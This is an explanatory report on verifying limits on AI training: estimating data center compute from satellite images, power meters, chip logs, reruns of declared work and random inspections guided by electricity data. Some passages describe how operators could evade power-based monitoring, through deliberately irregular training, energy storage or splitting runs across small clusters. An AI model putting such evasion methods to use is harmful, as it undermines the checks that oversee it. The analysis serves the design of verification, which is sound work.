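Epoch AI made its worst published mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It mistook the air-cooled units beside the building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. Tom's Hardware describes a closed loop in which hot water runs through fins on each side of the building while 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow air over the fins. From above, fans that wide are easy to mistake for those of a cooling tower, but a tower also evaporates water, so it removes much more heat per fan.

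Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. The entry relies on company disclosures, regulatory filings and images, and does not list the cooling model among its methods. Epoch AI caught the error because the figure was absurdly high. An estimate that was only 50% too high might well have gone unnoticed, and without American filings Epoch AI would have had less evidence to correct it.

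The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because their cooling is hard to see from above. For these, analysts have to use permits, generators or substations, which give a looser limit.

Forecasts are less certain than estimates of equipment already in place. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW of total power in late 2027, when its fourth building was due to open. Microsoft has since changed the layout, and Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings with 2.26 GW of IT power in the spring of 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 3.2 GW of total power, so the date and the number of buildings changed much more than the total power.

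Estimating capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment works best for showing that a site is smaller than claimed. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, despite claims of 1 GW. Even if the true figure had been twice as high, the site would have had cooling for only 700 MW. By August the site had nearly reached 1 GW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW.

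All of these figures are capacities. Epoch AI notes that the data centers it tracks typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, partly because equipment sits idle. A verifier who mistook the average use on a site's electricity bill for its capacity would therefore underestimate that capacity by 20–40%.

### From megawatts to chips

The next step is to divide the site's IT power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the other computing equipment:

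chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI derives values of 1.53 for the server overhead and 1.14 for the IT overhead from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. Multiplying the two gives about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt used by an AI chip.

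At Abilene, each Nvidia chip is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts, so it needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. A 103-megawatt building can hold about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 in Epoch AI's entry. Each chip does about as many 8-bit operations per second as 2.5 H100s, so a building holds roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 127,000 in the entry. The conversion to H100s uses peak speeds from data sheets, so it ignores differences in memory and networking that can slow a real training run.

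The arithmetic is easy at Abilene because the companies disclosed which chips they were installing. For most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from the owner's estimated purchases, assuming chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

A building's design sometimes indicates which chips it holds. Epoch AI noticed that some later buildings at Abilene had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. That suggested the same number of servers, each drawing a little more power, which fitted Nvidia's newer B300 chip. But the difference between the B200 and the B300 hardly affects the estimate of compute, and the same inference would be much harder without a known building of the same design for comparison.

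Knowing the chip's name may not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Estimation* reports that Epoch AI could not find the rated power of some Chinese chips, or of Google's TPU v5p. The v5p is one of four types of Google's own AI chips that Epoch AI lists for Omaha. The type assumed there greatly affects the compute estimate. Every building in this table has 79 MW of IT power.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents |
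|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

Building 5 would have ten times the compute of Building 1 on the same power. Even if a verifier's first estimate for a building is good, it could later be far too low. If Google replaced Building 1's chips with the newest ones and stayed within 79 MW, the building's compute could rise tenfold with little or no change visible from above.

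### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's biggest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its compute in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, using satellite images, Chinese disclosures and chip sales. They didn't have the kinds of permits and investor calls that are available for Abilene.

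The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, and one has no cooling equipment visible in the images. AI servers can be more than ten times as power-dense as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They found dense cooling on four apparently complete buildings in the West and South zones, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Huawei documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI.

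They then had to work out which buildings were running. In some images, the cooling tower fans had colored "ghosts". Satellite cameras often record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. Water vapor above a tower is another sign, because evaporative towers give off vapor when they are removing heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the evidence for each building.

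| Image date | What the image showed | Buildings judged to be running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with ghosts on some fans | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; no vapor above Building 4, which had a crane over it | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with ghosts on some fans and cars parked in front | 1 and 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
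| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with ghosts on some fans | 1, 4 and 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The fourth building, Building 2, looked almost finished in August. According to a local government announcement, it passed a completion step around September 23. Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers, so it expects the building to start running in late December.

Moving fans are good evidence that a cooling system is on, but weak evidence of how much it is cooling. Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, and Epoch AI added all 83 because of a finished exterior and fan motion in one image. An operator could run the fans to test them, or to cool the first few rows of servers while the rest of the building was empty.

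At Abilene, parked cars were a better guide to which buildings were operating than whether the buildings looked complete. On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars beside them than the first two buildings, so Epoch AI did not yet count them as fully operational. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating at the site, which matches the first two buildings alone. No similar company statement was available to settle the question at Horinger.

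Sometimes analysts have no visible sign of activity to use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* counted four buildings at VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, as running only because three months had passed since each looked structurally complete.

### Rack occupancy and chip sales at Horinger

Epoch AI allows for empty space at Horinger by multiplying each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the Horinger New Area. This reduces the estimate for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, or about 170 MW without Building 2. Because the 76% is an average for the whole development area, new AI buildings could be emptier if their owner is short of chips, or fuller if they are a flagship project that gets chips first.

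Cottier and Bye next used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months from sale to use. They concluded that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

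The estimate can be checked against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but 6% or 18% would be too. The comparison can therefore rule out an absurd estimate, but it doesn't narrow the interval much.

### Recomputing Horinger with different chips

Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions affect the estimate most. The Nvidia row uses the ratio of compute to IT power at Abilene. The Ascend 950 row uses Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 at Horinger, which should open in 2028 with Huawei's newer chips.

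| Assumption | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| True power lower by a factor of 1.4 | 121 MW | 58,000 |
| True power higher by a factor of 1.4 | 238 MW | 113,000 |
| Half the racks in use | 112 MW | 53,000 |
| All the racks in use | 224 MW | 107,000 |
| Ascend 950 chips | 170 MW | 47,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 chips | 170 MW | 210,000 |

The estimate depends most on the type of chip. Correcting an error in occupancy could raise it by at most about a third, because occupancy cannot exceed 100%, but if the site held Nvidia chips, the estimate would be 2.6 times as high. Newer chips do not always do more with the same power, as the Ascend 950 row shows. In Epoch AI's projection, Building 6 adds 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents.

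Huawei is unlikely to have filled its own flagship data center with a rival's chips, especially since American export controls restrict Nvidia's sales to China. The assumption that a site uses Huawei chips is much less certain at Ulanqab. Epoch AI estimates that this campus has 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. But Epoch AI describes ByteDance's ownership of the chips as speculative, and the actual owner might have bought different ones. With the Nvidia chips used at Abilene, the same campus would have about 273,000 H100-equivalents.

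How much this uncertainty matters depends on what an agreement limits. On the assumptions used earlier, 81,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months. The run would take 13 months at the bottom of Cottier and Bye's interval and about three and a half at the top. Under a limit on training runs of that size, Horinger would need monitoring whichever figure was right. Under a cap on the size of a machine, such as Aguirre's at about 100,000 H100s, the interval includes both legal and illegal sizes if the three buildings work as one machine. Better satellite images would not show whether the site exceeded the cap unless they also helped to identify the chips.

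## Establishing who uses a site and whether it is training a model

Even with an exact chip count at Horinger, a verifier would not know what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with a finished one (inference), and the building looks the same from above either way. Verifying an agreement that limits training therefore also requires evidence of who is using the chips and whether any of the work is training.

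### Landlord, operator, chip owner and tenant

Up to four parties can have a stake in one data center: one owns the building, another runs it, a third owns the chips, and a fourth rents them. Outsiders know how Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI divide these roles at Abilene mainly because the companies disclosed it. Epoch AI cautions that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret.

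Who uses VNET's campus in Ulanqab is as uncertain as who owns its chips. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the company that founded TikTok, as the user, but marks both this entry and the one for the owner as speculative. VNET has said the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests. Some training probably happens there, but it is unclear from this description whose it is or how large the runs are.

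It matters how much of a site each tenant uses, as well as who the tenant is. Under the assumptions used earlier, a company with all 123,000 H100-equivalents at Ulanqab could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about four months. If two companies had half each, each would need about eight months, and neither's machine would exceed Aguirre's cap of about 100,000 H100s.

The user may also be in a different country from the chips. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia that are meant for ByteDance. A verifier could check every site in China and still not find them.

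If inspectors found a forbidden run, they would have to decide whether to blame the tenant or the company that rented out the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments report violations, because they should notice them before a foreign verifier does. If they said nothing, other parties could suspect them of being complicit.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training on many chips proceeds in steps. In each step, all the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results while their power draw falls by about 30%. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so thousands of chips go through this cycle together, roughly once a second.

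During inference, power use varies irregularly from second to second, without a common rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the software keeps adding new ones and removing finished ones. Over a day, power use tends to follow user activity. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes inference servers scaling up together when millions of people open the same AI assistant at the start of a workday.

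The daily pattern is easy to measure but a poor test for training. A site that draws constant power day and night could be training a model, or it could be running a finished one on a large backlog of documents. The one-second rhythm is more specific to training, but a smart meter that records use every 15 minutes averages about 900 training steps into a single number.

### Detecting training at a facility's meter

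Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a faster meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power data. They adapted their training model from a published one based on measurements of chips and data centers, but they wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power data. In each simulated facility, one large workload accounted for 90% of peak power and eight small training jobs for the rest. The detector had to classify the large workload as training or inference.

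The pace of a real run drifts, because one overheating chip or congested cable slows every step. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once the pace drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving frequency:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
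2. In each frame, measure the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the frame's median, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.

path score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores highly because one narrow frequency band stays strong and moves slowly. With inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, and a path that follows it loses a point for every frequency step of about 0.06 cycles per second. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of five-minute windows without the large training run would exceed it.

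When the operator did not try to hide the runs, the method detected all of them at moderate drift in pace and 96% at the largest drift tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

At a 1% error rate, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day. That version raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

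### When the meter misleads

The method detects a rhythm in power use that activities other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and a power controller switching up and down. Three more elaborate tests, which used several features of the power data, all misclassified each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but only weak evidence of a violation.

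Permitted training is a bigger problem for most of the proposed agreements. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a company could lawfully train smaller models, and a large enough training run would also set off the alarm. The meter is most useful at a site whose owner has declared that no large-scale training happens there.

An operator can also try to disguise the rhythm. Of eight strategies tested, only making the work extremely irregular was effective. The best version hid 73% of five-minute windows, though a day of monitoring still caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same result. That would be very expensive for a company, but a government might accept it. Nobody knows whether the increase is as high for large models. Energy storage could also smooth the load before it reached the meter, and some operators may install it anyway to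 protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter on the chips' side of the storage. The study doesn't cover training methods in which the chips don't work in step.

Experiments on real hardware have used sensors much closer to the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current in a chip's power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the supply current of an Nvidia H200 doing its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

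Kimpson's method depends on reference recordings that accurately represent the permitted work. If the recordings omit a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which the verifier will notice. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong.

These results do not show that a facility meter would work. On a single chip, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. Testing the facility method requires many chips training together behind an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but do not yet have the equipment.

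### What total energy can reveal

A meter also records total energy, which should limit how much calculation a site could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found this limit to be loose. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do its declared work efficiently and spend the energy it saved on something else:

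largest hidden compute = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work in the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's maximum output in the declared format, so energy measurements alone rule out very little. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format.

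If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of peak capacity could still complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about ten days, but a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take 2.7 years. Even the tightest version of this check might therefore work for the loosest proposed limits but not the strictest.

### Who would have to allow the meter

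The facility method assumes that the verifier owns the meter, chooses its specifications and can tell if anyone has tampered with it. At a site on the grid, the home government could probably order the utility to install the meter at the substation, but a foreign verifier would need that government's consent.

At a site with behind-the-meter power, the verifier would need access to the operator's premises. Leases complicate this, because the landlord may control the incoming cables while the tenant controls the servers. The verifier also has to set the alarm threshold for each site. The most direct way is to record a period without large-scale training, but the verifier would again have to trust the operator that no such training was running.

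### The American statement about DeepSeek

Intelligence agencies may learn what a site is doing without any of this access, but other governments may be unable to check the agencies' claims. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which American rules barred Nvidia from shipping to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

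Outsiders can now check part of the statement. Training starts from random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. DePue found traces of those patterns in the published weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April. The traces matched Blackwell chips. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that this is strong evidence about which chips DeepSeek used to start training the models, but weaker evidence about which chips it used for the rest of the training.

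No one can tell from the weights where the chips were. They could have been in Inner Mongolia, as the official said, or in a rented data center abroad. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites unnamed people who say DeepSeek will put Huawei chips in a data center it is building in the region, which is consistent with the official's claim.

Satellite images would probably not show whether a site is training a model. DePue estimates that training the larger V4 model took two to three months on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip used for Abilene, those chips would need only about 5 MW, or 3% of the IT power estimated for Horinger. Clymer's automated detector missed every site below 10 MW. DePue's own method works only if the developer publishes the model, which a government with a secret program would not do.

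### What inspectors could check on site

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can learn roughly what computing and power infrastructure another state has, but has no reliable way to learn in detail what the computers are doing. The table applies that distinction to a single site.

| Question | Evidence available from outside | What the host would have to allow |
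|---|---|---|
| Is this a large AI data center? | Usually enough, from images and local records | Nothing |
| How much compute does it hold? | An estimate that depends heavily on the type of chip | A count of the chips |
| Who uses it? | Company statements, leaks and intelligence | Access to leases and customer records |
| Is it training a model? | Occasional clues, such as published weights | Power meters or network monitoring |
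| Is the run within the limit? | Very little | Logs, and a rerun of the declared work |

A chip count would remove the largest uncertainty in the estimate for Horinger, because inspectors could read the model name and serial number off each chip. They would need to repeat the count at intervals in case the operator swaps the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose using network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, to see what the chips are doing. Chips that are training one model together have to exchange results constantly, so the verifier could compare this traffic with the declared work. Both sides would have to inspect the taps beforehand, one to make sure they report accurately and the other to make sure they don't leak secrets. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips.

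The chips could also keep their own logs. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could record the chip's work and sign the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Many AI chips already have some version of this feature, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. The verifier would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is hard if the manufacturer is in the country under inspection.

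### Rerunning the work without revealing the model

An operator could falsify its declaration, so Baker and colleagues propose repeating some of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. The operator could send in its code, data and model, but only a very small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out.

During a training run, the operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier would pick some intervals at random. For each one, the secure cluster would load the copy from the start, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the result matched the next copy. Small differences between chips can change the exact numbers, so the check would have to allow some tolerance.

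The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share)^(number of intervals checked)

Checking 44 intervals would give a 99% chance of finding at least one false interval if 10% were false, but only a 36% chance if 1% were. In a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with 10,000 intervals, 44 intervals contain 0.44% of the work, which would take 1,000 H100s about 64 days. The secure cluster would therefore have to be fairly large, or the operator would have to save copies more often.

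The rerun can also confirm the size of the run. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number in the model that it uses for a given input) for each token (a fragment of text) in the data. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster could compare this total with the limit and report only whether the total was below it.

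A successful rerun shows that the declared run is genuine, but not that it was the only one, so the verifier also has to compare the declared work with the total chip time available. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s says its chips reached 30% of peak speed when they really reached 40%. A quarter of the chips' time would be free, enough for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. Rerunning the work on the same type of chip could expose the false figure by showing how fast the code runs.

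Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. The UK AI Security Institute ran a small pilot of a related idea with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using chip security features to test a model confidentially, but all the participants were cooperating. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort.

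## Searching for small hidden clusters with electricity data

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips exchange results constantly, but they can also split a run among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally, over the internet. A verifier then has no large building to look for. Satellite searches become unreliable for sites below about 10 MW, and a site with 16 chips uses less than 0.03 MW.

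Splitting a training run across sites takes extra compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that using sites linked by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections instead of one data center roughly triples the compute needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The extra compute generally grows with the number of sites, because separately trained copies of the model diverge. These figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from published distributed runs, the largest of which used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

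The chips still need electricity wherever they are. Parshall worked out how an American inspector could use the grid to look for them.

### What a 16-chip cluster looks like on a meter

Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses about as much electricity as twenty homes. It would stand out so clearly in a house that Parshall searches only the roughly 21 million commercial and industrial meters in the US.

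Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of them are busy by day and quiet at night, so their load factor (average use divided by peak use) is around 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor near 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

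If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,100 to check. The true number could be much higher, because the sample is mostly university and public buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. They conclude that a site with 100 H100s would blend in with millions of mid-size businesses. "Millions" looks too high given Parshall's count, but they are right that steady use alone doesn't identify an AI cluster.

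### Comparing meters up and down the line

The load factor test works only if the cluster has a meter that records its use. To find power that no customer meter records, a utility can use energy balancing. It compares a meter upstream, for instance where a line leaves a substation, with all the customer meters downstream:

unexplained power = upstream reading − total of downstream readings − expected losses in the wires

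Suppose the upstream meter reads 2,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 1,900, and the wires should lose 74. The remaining 26 kilowatts are being used but not billed. However, a 1% error in the upstream reading would be 20 kilowatts, almost as much as the cluster draws. It is therefore easier to look for a sudden change in the unexplained power than to judge its level.

Parshall tried this with data from the Caltech campus. After balancing, the unexplained power typically varied by about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so the increase from a cluster switching on would be five to seven times the usual variation. But about once a day, something ordinary caused a jump of 19 to 24 kilowatts, nearly as much as a cluster would. The campus meters took a reading every second, whereas utilities usually have readings every 15 minutes or every hour, from hundreds or thousands of customers on one line. Parshall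 has not tested the method on such a line.

Balancing also cannot find a cluster whose electricity somebody pays for, because that power appears in both the upstream and the downstream readings and cancels out.

### Cannabis farms and bitcoin mines

Utilities have been finding hidden loads of about this size for years. The best-documented case is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers stole electricity from the public utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that each site used 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting, and that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing at the peak.

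According to BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, more than 60% of growing operations were stealing power, which cost other customers about $100 million a year, and smart meters cut theft by over 80%. In another fact sheet, BC Hydro estimated that theft was about 850 gigawatt-hours a year before the meters and said it was on track to fall to 175 or less. A politician accused the utility of inventing the estimates to justify the meters. BC Hydro denied this and cited a university study that supported its figures.

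Even if the reduction was as large as BC Hydro says, energy balancing probably caused little of it. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the utility began connecting its upstream devices to the system only in October 2014. Most of the early reduction came from the customer meters and from software that searched their data for odd patterns.

The growers also adapted. BC Hydro says theft rose sharply after a law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. When the utility got better at catching thieves, growers had a reason to pay for power instead. Carney (2018) reports in *BC Hydro Handing Customer Information to Police Without Warrants* that the utility was earning about $50 million a year from growing operations it knew of, and that it did not volunteer their names to the police. An inspector would therefore need to search for unusual customers and unbilled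 power at the same time.

Bitcoin mining in China is a less encouraging precedent. In June 2021, officials in Sichuan ordered the closure of 26 mining projects that the state grid company had flagged, and in September the central government ordered a search of electricity data for abnormal use. Yet Cambridge researchers estimated that China still had 22% of the world's bitcoin computing that month, which they took as a sign of extensive underground mining. The crackdown was only a few months old, but bitcoin mining on that scale uses far more power than a few hundred small AI clusters.

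### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

A cluster could also share a meter with a larger business, whose own electricity use would hide it. Parshall assumes that an inspector would notice a cluster that used more than a fifth of its host's power, so a host for 16 chips must use at least 128 kilowatts on average. About 235,000 American sites use that much. Inspectors could not tell from the data which of them had a cluster, so they would have to visit some at random.

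The number of visits follows from a short calculation. If there are N possible hosts and inspectors visit n of them, each cluster has a chance of n/N of receiving a visit. With k clusters, the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to equal 0.05, which gives:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed within two years would need 131 clusters of 16 chips. With 235,000 possible hosts (N) and 131 clusters (k), inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits over the two years, covering about 2% of the hosts. If they spread the visits evenly, they would have a 77% chance of finding at least one cluster in the first year.

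A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, and the number of visits rises to about 48,000 because there are fewer clusters to find. A two-year run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 20 chips, or two clusters, and the formula gives 182,000 visits, more than three-quarters of the possible hosts. Random inspection is therefore a plausible way to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

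A split run needs extra compute and therefore more clusters, which helps inspectors. The MIRI draft also caps the memory of unregistered clusters, which makes split training less efficient. With that cap, Parshall's 10²⁶ FLOP run needs 298 clusters instead of 131, and inspectors need fewer than half as many visits. Larger clusters are also easier to search for, since fewer than a thousand sites could mask one with 2,048 chips. About 330 visits a year would be enough to find a single cluster of that size.

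Nuclear inspectors use similar arithmetic. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses its sample sizes based on the chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to account for a significant quantity of nuclear material.

Parshall compares the workload with that of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, which carried out 30,273 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. The 131-cluster case needs about 2,650 visits a year, a small fraction of OSHA's total. The 13-cluster case needs about 24,000, which would take an agency nearly as large as OSHA. The comparison makes the method look slightly more feasible than it is, because more than half of OSHA's inspections followed complaints, injuries or referrals, and the agency chose only 13,962 through its own programs. OSHA's total was also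 down from 34,625 the year before, and ISHN reports that the Trump administration's budget proposed 24,929 inspections for 2026.

Whether 95% is the right target depends on how much a cheat could gain. In Parshall's model, a rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of escaping times the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. With a 95% chance of being caught, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. That should deter most companies, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might still take the risk.

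### Missed clusters and false alarms

The base case assumes that inspectors know the clusters' size, that every visit to the right site succeeds, and that meter data has already exposed every cluster in a host too small to mask it. Parshall relaxes each assumption.

If inspectors don't know the cluster size, they have to check the possible hosts for every size. If they miss the cluster on half their visits to the right site, perhaps because the racks look like ordinary servers, they need twice as many visits to find a run split among more than four sites. With fewer sites they need more than twice as many, because they would have to return to businesses they had already checked, where they may well miss the cluster again.

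To test the third assumption, Parshall added a simulated cluster to the records of 804 real meters and flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. When the results are weighted to match the American mix of businesses, this test missed 17–26% of the clusters it should have caught. Random visits would then have to cover those businesses too, which multiplies the number of visits for 16-chip clusters by 1.9. The last column is for the case where that factor applies and half of the visits fail.

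| Size of run | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year, base case | Visits a year if the cluster size is unknown | Visits a year if half of visits fail and the simple test is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 | about 92,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 | about 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 | about 1,000 |

Even the unfavorable cases stay well below OSHA's workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, but they exceed it at 10²⁵ FLOP, by a factor of three in the last column.

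These counts cover only the random visits. Inspectors would also have to follow up on businesses flagged by mistake from the meter data. With no cluster added, Parshall's simple test flagged 17 of the 804 meters. About 1.22 million American accounts average at least as much power as one cluster, so the same rate would flag roughly 26,000 of them. A phone call or a look at building permits might resolve many of these cases, but the follow-up could easily take more work than the random visits.

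Faster meters would not solve this yet. Parshall also tried to detect the rhythm of training from further up the grid, and the method often worked on campus data. But at its target of one false alarm a day per line, it would produce about 6 million false alarms a month across the country's roughly 200,000 local lines.

Finding a small cluster would not prove a violation, because universities and companies would presumably own many legal ones. Inspectors would have to show that the one they found was working with others on a forbidden run, and then find the others.

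Parshall also leaves out clusters that generate their own electricity. A generator for 26 kilowatts is small enough to be unremarkable at many businesses.

### The privacy of meter data

Parshall cites a program at Sacramento's public utility, SMUD, as evidence that the search is practical. SMUD identified customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster uses, and gave their addresses to police looking for cannabis. A court has since ruled the program unlawful.

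The police had asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers, according to the digital rights group EFF, which helped represent the people who sued. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips. The program relied on an exception in California's privacy statute for an "ongoing investigation", but the court held that searching whole zip codes without any report of a crime did not qualify. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered SMUD to stop giving police such data unless an investigation was under way.

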